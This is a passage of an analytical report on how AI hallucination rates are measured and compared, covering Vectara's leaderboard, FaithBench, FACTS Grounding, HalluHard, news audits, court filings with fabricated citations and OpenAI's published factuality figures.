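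Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers per hundred questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

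## Summaries checked against a source document

When a model summarizes a document, the source contains the facts it needs, so an unsupported statement usually means that the model misread the text or added something. Vectara's leaderboard measures how often summaries contain such statements. On its original set of short documents, the lowest hallucination rates fell below 1% by 2025. Late that year Vectara switched to longer articles, and the rates of several leading models rose above 10%.

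Vectara has a commercial interest in these results. It sells the detector that scores the summaries and a "Hallucination Corrector", and it recommends both at the end of the post that introduced the new articles. In August 2025, one of its models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, was fifth on the leaderboard.

### How Vectara scores a summary

For the original test, Vectara sent each model 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and asked for a concise summary of each that used only the passage. Vectara's detector, HHEM, then scored each summary between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries with such a score. Because the rate is calculated per summary, a summary with one invented date counts the same as one with five.

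Vectara uses a detector because it can't hire people to check every new model. It also argues that checking a summary is easier than writing one without errors, since checking requires an understanding of the language but little factual knowledge.

Models sometimes refuse to summarize a document, often because a content filter reacts to a word in it. The first edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, from November 2023, compared 12 models on the 831 documents that all of them had summarized. In the new version, Vectara calculates each model's hallucination rate from only the articles that model summarized, and also publishes its answer rate, the share of articles it summarized. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles. If it would hallucinate on 10 of 100 articles but refuses 5 of those 10, its rate drops from 10% to 5.3% (5/95). Vectara's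 chart of the best 25 models requires an answer rate of at least 95%, which this model would just meet. Most models answer more than 99% of the time, so this probably matters little.

A model could also get a perfect score by copying sentences from the article. Vectara acknowledges this and says it doesn't measure the quality of summaries.

### The original documents, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* was 3.0%, for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. By August 2025, the leaderboard listed Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B at 0.6% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7%.

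These figures overstate the progress because Vectara changed the detector in between. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* introduced a new version of the detector and a leaderboard that used it. With the new detector, GPT-4's rate fell from 3.0% to 1.8%, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude 2 rose from 8.5% to 17.4%. The average length of each model's summaries stayed the same to a tenth of a word, so Vectara seems to have rescored the same summaries.

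Rates from a single edition are easier to compare. These are all from August 2025:

| Company | Model from 2023 | Model from 2024 | Model from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, 1.8% | GPT-4o, 1.5% | GPT-5 at high effort, 1.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, 17.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% | Claude Opus 4.1, 4.2% |
| Google | PaLM 2, 14.1% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 9.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview), 2.6% |
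| Meta | Llama 2 70B, 5.9% | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.9% | Llama 4 Maverick, 4.6% |

Google's and Anthropic's models improved a lot, though most of Anthropic's gain came before 2025. OpenAI's main models were already below 2% in 2023 and had little room to improve.

By then the test could no longer separate the best models. With 831 documents, 0.6% is about 5 summaries and GPT-5's 1.4% is about 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

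### The longer articles

Vectara said it replaced the documents because of this clustering at the top. The new set has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are complex, and Vectara's examples of these include a page from a technical manual that explains which pins control how a device starts up. The simple articles include a journalist's account of her panic attacks.

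Vectara had published the original documents, so developers could have trained on them, but it keeps the new ones private. It also changed the prompt, which now tells the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, and limits the summary to 20% of the article's length.

When the new version launched in late 2025, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, with Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 not far behind. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also above 10%, as were four reasoning models that Vectara had scored on the original documents:

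| Model | Original documents, August 2025 | New articles, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% at high effort, 4.9% at minimal effort | above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3%, or 7.7% for a later version | above 10% |

The new test seems to measure something partly different from the original. Harder articles alone should have raised every model's rate and left the order roughly the same. Flash-Lite's rate hardly changed, though it had been behind 43 other models on the original documents, including GPT-5 at high effort.

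Summary length may partly explain the error rates. According to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a description of the project by the software agency DEV.co, the longest articles have about 24,000 words, so the prompt allows summaries of up to 4,800 words. A longer summary makes more claims, so it is more likely to contain at least one error. Vectara found higher rates for longer articles and for complex ones.

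The reason so many reasoning models did badly is less clear. On the original documents, reasoning often didn't raise the hallucination rate. OpenAI's o3-mini had a rate of 0.8% at high effort, and GPT-5 did better when it reasoned more. o3 was an exception, at 6.8%. Its summaries were as long as GPT-4o's, so length can't explain why its rate was more than four times as high. Reasoning models may draw more conclusions from a text, which the new prompt forbids, but Vectara didn't test that explanation in its launch results.

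Vectara was still updating the leaderboard in May 2026. By then it was using a different version of the detector, HHEM-2.3, so later rates may not be comparable with those from the launch.

### How reliable the detector is

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Vectara, had people check summaries from the leaderboard. They chose 75 passages for which five automatic detectors disagreed about many of the summaries, and used ten models' summaries of each, 750 in all. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked every doubtful phrase and gave it one of three labels. "Unwanted" hallucinations contradict the passage, or are neither supported by it nor true. "Benign" ones are true or reasonable additions, like those in DeepSeek-R1's summaries, and "questionable" ones are phrases readers could disagree about.

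The researchers then tested detectors against these labels, counting a summary as hallucinated if it contained anything unwanted or questionable. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Random guessing scores 50%. HHEM-2.1 scored 55%, and GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 56%. The best method, which has GPT-4o check the summary claim by claim, scored 62%.

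These scores are low partly because Bao and colleagues chose hard cases. The detectors would do better on ordinary summaries, most of which are easy to judge, though Bao and colleagues also report accuracy below 80% on two other collections. But when a model's hallucination rate is near 1%, a few hard cases can determine its place on the leaderboard.

For 9 of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector passed as consistent. For the model with a 0.6% rate, HHEM flagged only that share of summaries, so its false alarms can't exceed 0.6%. But it could have missed any number of hallucinations, so the true rate could be a good deal higher.

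People also find these judgments hard. When the annotators worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, their agreement in telling unwanted hallucinations from fully consistent summaries reached 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.58 when they also had to separate out the questionable ones.

The next table compares the annotators' findings with the leaderboard of August 2025. The leaderboard may have used slightly different versions of some models.

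| Model | Leaderboard rate | Summaries with an unwanted hallucination | Summaries with a hallucination of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 40% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | 44% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.8% | 73% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.6% | 48% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.0% | 48% | 68% |

The percentages in the last two columns are high because the passages were hard, so only the order is informative. Bao and colleagues found that their ranking generally matched the leaderboard at the time. It matches the August 2025 edition less closely. Of the ten models, Qwen2.5-7B had the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, but annotators found unwanted hallucinations in more of its summaries than in any other model's.

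Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third of the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but came seventh when benign and questionable ones counted too. About a fifth of its summaries contained benign hallucinations, which are true additions to the source, and nothing worse. Vectara's prompt forbids such additions, so counting them is a fair test of whether a model follows instructions. But a reader worried about being misled would care more about the unwanted hallucinations.

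A different detector can also reverse the order of two models. FaithJudge is a language model that judges new outputs after seeing examples that people have annotated. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 12.5% for o3-mini at high effort and 9.8% for the later version of DeepSeek-R1. On Vectara's leaderboard, o3-mini had the lower rate, at 0.8% against 7.7%. The two leaderboards use different material as well as different detectors, so the detector may not be the only cause.

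### Google's FACTS Grounding

Google's test also gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, but it covers question answering and rewriting as well as summarizing. People wrote the requests and avoided any that needed creativity, expert knowledge or mathematics. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the test has 1,719 examples, and Google keeps half of them private.

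*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes two stages of grading. Judge models first disqualify responses that don't do what the user asked, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining responses. Suppose a user asks why a company's revenue fell, and the model replies that the report discusses revenue. The document supports that reply, but the judges would disqualify it because it doesn't answer the question. Vectara's test leaves out refusals and very short answers, but doesn't otherwise check whether a response does what the user asked.

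Google originally used three models from competing companies as judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and combined their verdicts so that no single model's bias would decide the result. Combining verdicts doesn't correct mistakes that all the judges make. Bao and colleagues tried Google's grading prompt with four OpenAI models, and each judged the hard summaries less accurately than it did with a simpler prompt. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 56% to 52%, where guessing would score 50%.

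Gemini 2.0 Flash led Google's first results with 83.6%, so about 16% of its responses were evasive or not fully supported. Two versions of the same model hallucinated in 0.7% and 1.3% of summaries of Vectara's original documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduces a second version of Google's test, which keeps the same requests but uses newer judges, so the new scores may not be comparable with the earlier ones either.

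### Good summaries, poor memory

Results for two models from late 2025 suggest that Vectara's test is not a good indicator of how truthful models are overall, although Vectara describes it as one. DeepSeek V3.2 was among the leaders on Vectara's new articles, and Gemini 3 Pro was outside the top 25. But when Jackson and colleagues asked models to answer questions from memory, Gemini 3 Pro got 56% right, compared with at most 33% for DeepSeek V3.2, and gave fewer wrong answers.

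The two tests require different abilities. A model answering from memory must have learned the fact, which depends heavily on the model's size, and must decide whether to answer. A summarizer can take every fact from the article and leave out whatever it finds unclear, so even a very small model can do well. On Vectara's original documents, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, hallucinated in 3.7% of its summaries, slightly less often than Claude Opus 4.1.

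Broader knowledge can raise a model's hallucination rate on Vectara's test, because the model can add more true details that aren't in the source document, as DeepSeek-R1 did. Vectara's launch results don't separate true additions from false ones, so it is unclear how much of Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% rate comes from true additions.

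## Long answers, web search and everyday use

People often ask chatbots for long explanations without providing a source document, and researchers grade such answers one claim at a time. On HalluHard, a demanding test from February 2026, the best system had a hallucination rate of about 30% even with web search. Studies of news questions, ordinary conversations and court filings also find many errors, but their figures depend on what people ask and whether they check the answers, as well as on the models.

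### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

The method became widely used with FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. They had models write biographies, split each one into short claims, and calculated the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT's share was 58%. True claims that were missing from Wikipedia counted as unsupported.

Google's LongFact (2024) covered more subjects and replaced Wikipedia with a web search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how LongFact's checker, SAFE, works. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the short excerpts that Google returns, and writes another query based on what it has found. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE never opens the web pages, so it may reject a true claim if the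 evidence is in a table or a footnote, and an ambiguous excerpt can make a false claim look correct.

Recent models make few errors on these tests when they can browse the web. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* charts seven of the company's models, with rates from 0.8% to 9.6% on the two parts of LongFact and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore. Five of the seven also appear in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, where no rate is above 5.7%.

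Short questions have become easy for models that can search the web, too. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with thinking and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. Since about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are probably faulty, models have little room to improve. LongFact's topics are also well documented online, so Fan and colleagues wanted questions that would stay difficult for a model with a search engine.

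### How HalluHard works

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The legal questions come mostly from an earlier study of legal research tools. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues used papers published up to 2023 because these could have been in the models' training data. Half of the papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had between 5 and 30.

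A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so the model being tested gives three answers per conversation. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims, so the grader can check whether each source exists and matches its citation, and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation was correct, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. Someone who only checked that the paper existed would have missed the error.

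The grader, which uses GPT-5 mini, searches up to five times for each claim and can stop early if it has enough evidence. Unlike SAFE, it opens web pages and PDFs and picks out the most relevant passages. To test it, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims about research papers. The grader agreed with them on 97% of the verdicts about sources and 88% of those about content, compared with 94% and 82% for SAFE. The students agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time. The sample is small and covers only one subject, and the grader's mistakes on content could change the order of models with similar scores.

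Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader instead looks for software packages, functions and settings that don't exist. One invented function makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. HalluHard's average therefore combines three rates measured per claim with one measured per response.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three cited subjects and checked five random claims per answer, or up to 1,500 claims per subject. They say this allows a fair comparison between models that write different amounts. Checking a fixed number of claims prevents long answers from dominating the result, but a model that makes a few safe claims can still score better than one that gives a fuller explanation.

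### Larger models, thinking and follow-up questions

These are the hallucination rates, rounded to whole percentages, for some of the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Fan and colleagues tested:

| Model | Average | Programming | Legal cases | Medical guidelines | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 85% | 71% | 77% | 95% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 50% | 53% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 65% | 41% | 47% | 84% | 87% |
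| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 37% | 46% | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 54% | 32% | 34% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking and search | 38% | 16% | 36% | 49% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 63% | 67% | 96% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 37% | 52% | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 26% | 45% | 86% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 30% | 29% | 33% | 29% | 30% |

The 84% hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 on research papers can include true claims, because a correct statement about a statistical method counts as a hallucination if the model attributes it to a paper that doesn't contain it. Without search, the model has to remember both the fact and its source, and the source is often harder to remember. These rates are therefore not comparable with those from LongFact, where any source can support a claim.

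Each company's larger models did better than its smaller ones. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 in all four subjects, with and without thinking. Thinking lowered the average rate by 7 points for GPT-5 and 5 for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2's rate on medical guidelines rose slightly. Thinking made almost no difference for DeepSeek V3.2, which averaged 75.8% without it and 76.8% with it.

More thinking did not reliably lower hallucination rates. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without thinking, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings. Both models cited more sources at higher effort, which gave them more opportunities for error. Because the grader checks at most five claims per answer, the rates don't measure how many unsupported claims the full text contains.

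Errors also carry over from one answer to the next. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose over the conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. The model processes the whole conversation before each reply, so Fan and colleagues think its earlier mistakes lead to new ones. In programming the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. A request to build a whole program gives the model more opportunities to invent functions than a request to fix one line.

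Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions to find out when they abstain, some about artworks and papers that don't exist and others about real but obscure ones. Models declined to answer more often about invented items than about obscure ones, where they were more likely to guess. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves some trace in the training data, so the model has a chance of guessing correctly. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake about Andrej Karpathy, whose name it recognized even though it couldn't identify which papers he had written.

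### What web search changes

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average, from 60% to 30%, and lowered GPT-5.2's from 54% to 38%. Without programming, the average includes only claim-level rates, and search lowered it from about 71% to 31% for Opus and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2.

For research papers, the published figures let us separate claims that cite a wrong or nonexistent source from claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. The last two columns below are calculated.

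| Model | Source wrong or nonexistent | Source correct, claim unsupported | Source correct, claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

With web search, bad references fell by about four fifths for both GPT-5.2 and Opus. GPT-5.2 still attached almost as many unsupported claims to real sources as it did without search. But among claims with a correct reference, the share that the source didn't support fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

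A search result can often confirm a paper's title and authors, but the details are in the full text. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are mainly available as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which probably explains part of the difference between the two. An encyclopedia article is easier to open and summarize, though a specialist may prefer an answer based on the original research.

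Users who check whether a reference exists would catch nearly half of Opus's unsupported claims about research papers when it answers without web search. When it answers with search, they would catch only about a quarter this way and would have to read the source to find the rest.

Search did not help every model in every subject. With search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases went from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate on programming went from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, but neither case shows the large improvement seen in other subjects. Search can still help with programming questions, since it halved GPT-5.2's rate on them.

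Fan and colleagues tested search in only these two models. They left out Gemini because their grader could not open the links it returned. The open models they tested had no built-in search.

The web can also mislead a model. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects factual questions for which a search returns conflicting, irrelevant or unhelpful results. Its hardest set includes only questions that strong models without reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, almost never answered correctly, so it can't measure how often search fails in normal use. Still, it shows why high scores on SimpleQA, where a search usually finds the answer, may not carry over to disputed or poorly documented subjects.

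### Chatbots and the news

News questions are a common case in which the web contains both the correct answer and a false one. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating online. It presents each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Its audits of August 2024 and August 2025 had very different results. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the first two.

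| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected the false claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard's headline finding was that the chatbots repeated falsehoods nearly twice as often as before, but they also rejected more of them. Per hundred prompts, they gave 31 more answers, of which 14 were correct and 17 repeated the false claim. OpenAI's o3 had shown much the same pattern on PersonQA.

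NewsGuard links the change to web search. Chatbots that used to decline questions about recent events, often because their training data ended too early, began to search for an answer and sometimes relied on unreliable sites. However, the audit doesn't compare the same chatbot with search on and off, and the claims differ from year to year because it uses current falsehoods. In one third of the prompts, the user asks for help spreading a false claim. A chatbot that complies may have recognized the claim as false, so this is a different failure from misinforming someone who asks a sincere question.

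The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied how AI assistants answer ordinary news questions. In the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, journalists reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news and found significant problems in 51% of them. Of the answers that cited the BBC, 19% introduced factual errors such as wrong dates or numbers. Of the quotations attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article.

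The larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the same four assistants and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, and 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

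The 20% is the closest of these figures to a hallucination rate. The 45% also includes missing sources, missing context and opinion presented as fact. Both studies asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible. This let journalists check the answers against articles they knew well, but it made attribution a larger part of the task than it is for most users. The second study added languages, countries and reviewers, so the fall from 51% to 45% is not a measured improvement.

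### Ordinary conversations

Few studies have checked chatbots' answers to a representative sample of what people ask them. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) came fairly close in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. They grouped English conversations by subject, sampled 400 in proportion to group size, and had people check all 800 answers. However, the conversations date from April to August 2023, and the models are long out of date.

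The checkers marked 31.4% of the answers as hallucinations. Their definition includes answers that contradict themselves or don't address the question, such as a description of amphetamine given to a user who had asked about making it. Answers that contradicted known facts made up 19.6% of the total. The hallucination rate was 60% for questions about mathematics and numbers. The checkers agreed only moderately with one another, so another team might report a noticeably different rate.

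About 41% of the conversations contained at least one hallucination. If hallucinations in a conversation's two answers were independent, a rate of 31.4% per answer would mean that about 53% of conversations had at least one. The actual figure is lower because hallucinations tend to occur in the same conversations, perhaps because some subjects are harder or because one mistake leads to another.

Ren and colleagues left out fiction and programming, which are hard to grade objectively, and kept only conversations with exactly two questions, so their result doesn't describe all use, even for 2023. Developers can draw on far more conversations, and OpenAI has measured error rates on its own users' traffic.

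### Court filings with invented citations

When lawyers submit a chatbot's citations without checking them, its mistakes become public because opposing lawyers and judges look the cases up. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker listed 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, a court ordered two attorneys to pay more than $110,000 over filings with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

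These totals are secondhand and need some caution, partly because the same article misreports Grok 4.20's conditional rate on AA-Omniscience as a share of all questions. If the totals are right, the tracker grew by about 1,400 cases in one year, seven times the number it had listed before. The increase may include older cases that were found late.

Similar mistakes occur outside the courts. According to Voss, Deloitte Australia gave a partial refund in October 2025 for a government review that cost about AU$440,000, because the review contained fabricated academic citations and an invented quotation.

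### Why incidents can increase while error rates fall

The number of court filings known to contain invented citations depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, how many of those drafts contain an invented citation, how many of the errors reach the court, and how many someone then notices. Only the number of drafts with an invented citation depends directly on the model's error rate.

Suppose lawyers prepare 1,000 filings with a chatbot, 10% of the drafts contain an invented case, and the lawyers catch 90% of these. Ten bad filings reach the courts. Later, lawyers prepare 10,000 filings with a better model that invents a case in only 4% of drafts, but they catch only 80% of the errors. Now 80 bad filings reach the courts, eight times as many as before, even though the model's error rate has fallen by more than half.

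People may check a model's answers less as the model improves. A lawyer who used to find a false citation in every second draft may stop looking citations up after twenty drafts without one. Web search could also reduce checking, because a link to a real judgment looks trustworthy even if the judgment doesn't support the argument. But judges and opposing lawyers may check more citations after reading about earlier cases involving false ones, so more of the errors would become known.

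People may also give better models harder work, which can raise the average error rate even if the model improves at every task. Say an old model makes errors in 2% of easy answers and 30% of hard ones, and 10% of requests are hard, so its overall error rate is 4.8%. A new model makes errors in 1% of easy answers and 20% of hard ones, but 40% of the requests it receives are hard, so its overall rate is 8.6%.

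HalluHard can separate the model's contribution from these changes because it gives every model the same starting questions and uses the same grader to check the answers. It can also isolate the effect of search by testing a model with and without it. NewsGuard counts refusals separately from repeated falsehoods, but the claims it tests also change, so a shift in its figures may not reflect a change in the chatbots. The broadcasters' studies count poor sourcing separately from inaccuracy, but they also didn't keep the same questions from one study to the next.

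The count of court cases is good evidence that invented citations still reach judges, and more often than before, but it does not show why. The error rate per draft could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. To identify the cause, researchers would need to know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, which models and search tools they used, and how many false citations they removed before filing.

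## What developers report about their own models

Developers can test their models on material that outsiders never see, including users' conversations. OpenAI does this and publishes the results in system cards. In nearly all the comparisons OpenAI has published since o3's poor results on PersonQA, the newer model did better. But between August 2025 and September 2026 OpenAI changed the prompts, the kinds of error it counted and the models it compared, so its figures don't form a single trend.

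### GPT-5 on ChatGPT conversations

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 as two main models. The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking succeeded o3, and the faster gpt-5-main succeeded GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of all four on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing enabled. A language model with web access extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for minor and major errors. The results below come from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, except for the last column, which is calculated.

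| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | False claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

gpt-5-thinking averaged 0.5 fewer correct claims and about 0.8 fewer false claims per response than o3. This was a much better tradeoff than o3's on PersonQA, where o3 gave more correct answers than o1 but added even more wrong ones. gpt-5-main improved on GPT-4o partly by making about 16% fewer claims in total, and its share of false claims was also 26% lower.

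The 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking is the share of its responses that OpenAI found to have a major error, so it excludes responses with only minor errors. If each of the seven or eight claims in a response independently had a 4.5% chance of being false, about 29% of responses would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that share, but faulty responses would have to average about seven false claims each to bring it down to 4.8%.

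OpenAI checked the grader by having people judge the same claims, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI then reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Disagreement on a quarter of the claims is still a lot when the measured error rate is below 5%, although the sample may have included more doubtful claims than usual. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates themselves, since the same grader judged all four models.

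### The public tests in the GPT-5 card

OpenAI also ran LongFact and FActScore, whose prompts are public, and published the instructions it gave the grader. The grader, o3, listed the claims in each response, then checked them in batches of ten with its browsing tool and marked each one true, false or unsure. gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, both with and without browsing. In OpenAI's chart, gpt-5-thinking's error rates with browsing seem to be about 1% or lower, compared with 4.5% on the ChatGPT prompts. Using o3 to grade its own answers is a weakness, but any bias would more likely favor o3 than GPT-5.

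The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA without web access. The first two columns below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 40/45 = 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46/46 = 100% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 47/54 = 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 52/56 = 93% |
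| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 31/89 = 35% |

From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 13%, while the share of false claims on the ChatGPT prompts fell by 65%. Browsing can't be the whole reason, because gpt-5-thinking also did far better than o3 on the long-answer tests with browsing off. A likelier explanation is that a long answer can leave out an uncertain date and still be useful. When that date is the whole answer, as on SimpleQA, the model has to guess or abstain, and gpt-5-thinking still mostly guessed. Both gpt-5-thinking-mini and the smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, abstained far more often.

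The o3 figures in this table differ from those OpenAI published four months earlier, when o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong. OpenAI notes that it tests the latest versions of its live models, so their scores can differ between documents. The 5-point change in o3's accuracy is larger than gpt-5-thinking's 1-point lead over the newer o3 figure.

### Why GPT-5's rate seemed to fall from 4.5% to 1.1%

GPT-5.2 followed in December 2025. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes almost the same test, with prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, a grader with web access, and separate rates for false claims and for responses with a major error. It reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking did as well as its predecessors or slightly better, and that with browsing on, fewer than 1% of the model's claims were false in each of five fields: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law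 and regulation, academic essays, and current events.

The news site Aigazine gives overall figures from the card for three models. They look very different from the August results:

| | GPT-5 Thinking, August card | GPT-5 Thinking, December card | GPT-5.1 Thinking, December card | GPT-5.2 Thinking, December card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 4.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

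Aigazine is a weak source, but OpenAI's own launch post supports at least one of its numbers. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 91.2% of GPT-5.1's answers with search had no errors, so 8.8% had at least one, which matches Aigazine's figure.

In the December card, the rate of false claims is only about a quarter lower for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5. Comparing the 0.8% for GPT-5.2 with the 4.5% from August would make the drop look like more than 80% in four months.

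OpenAI doesn't explain in its text why GPT-5's own figure changed. An updated version of GPT-5 might account for the lower rate of false claims, but a more accurate model should also have had fewer responses with a major error, and that rate went up. Leaving out minor errors would also lower the rate of false claims, but it couldn't raise the rate of responses with a major error, which never included minor ones.

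The responses in OpenAI's December test of gpt-5-thinking probably contained many more claims than those in the August test. In August, the model made about 7.5 claims per response, of which 0.34 were false. If it still made 7.5 claims in December, a rate of 1.1% would mean only 0.08 false claims per response. For 7.3% of responses to contain a major error, nearly every false claim would have to be a major one, and hardly any two could occur in the same response. OpenAI may have picked prompts that need longer answers, or the grader may have split answers more finely. For example, only the year is wrong in the sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905". A grader that treats it as one claim finds an error rate of 100%, while one that separates the prize, the field and the year finds 33%.

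Longer answers alone could explain both changes. The additional claims would mostly be correct, which would lower the first rate, but they would also give the model more chances to make a major error. A stricter standard for major errors may also have contributed.

### How much GPT-5.2 improved

OpenAI's launch post says that responses with errors were 30% less common in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-5.1. This applies to answers written with a search tool and the highest reasoning effort. OpenAI's detailed results also include answers without search, where the improvement was much smaller:

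| Answers with errors | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With search | 8.8% | 6.1% | −31% |
| Without search | 12.7% | 12.0% | −6% |

So most of the advertised gain appeared only when the models could search. The match with Aigazine's 8.8% also suggests that "errors" here means major errors. If so, an answer "without errors" can still contain minor ones.

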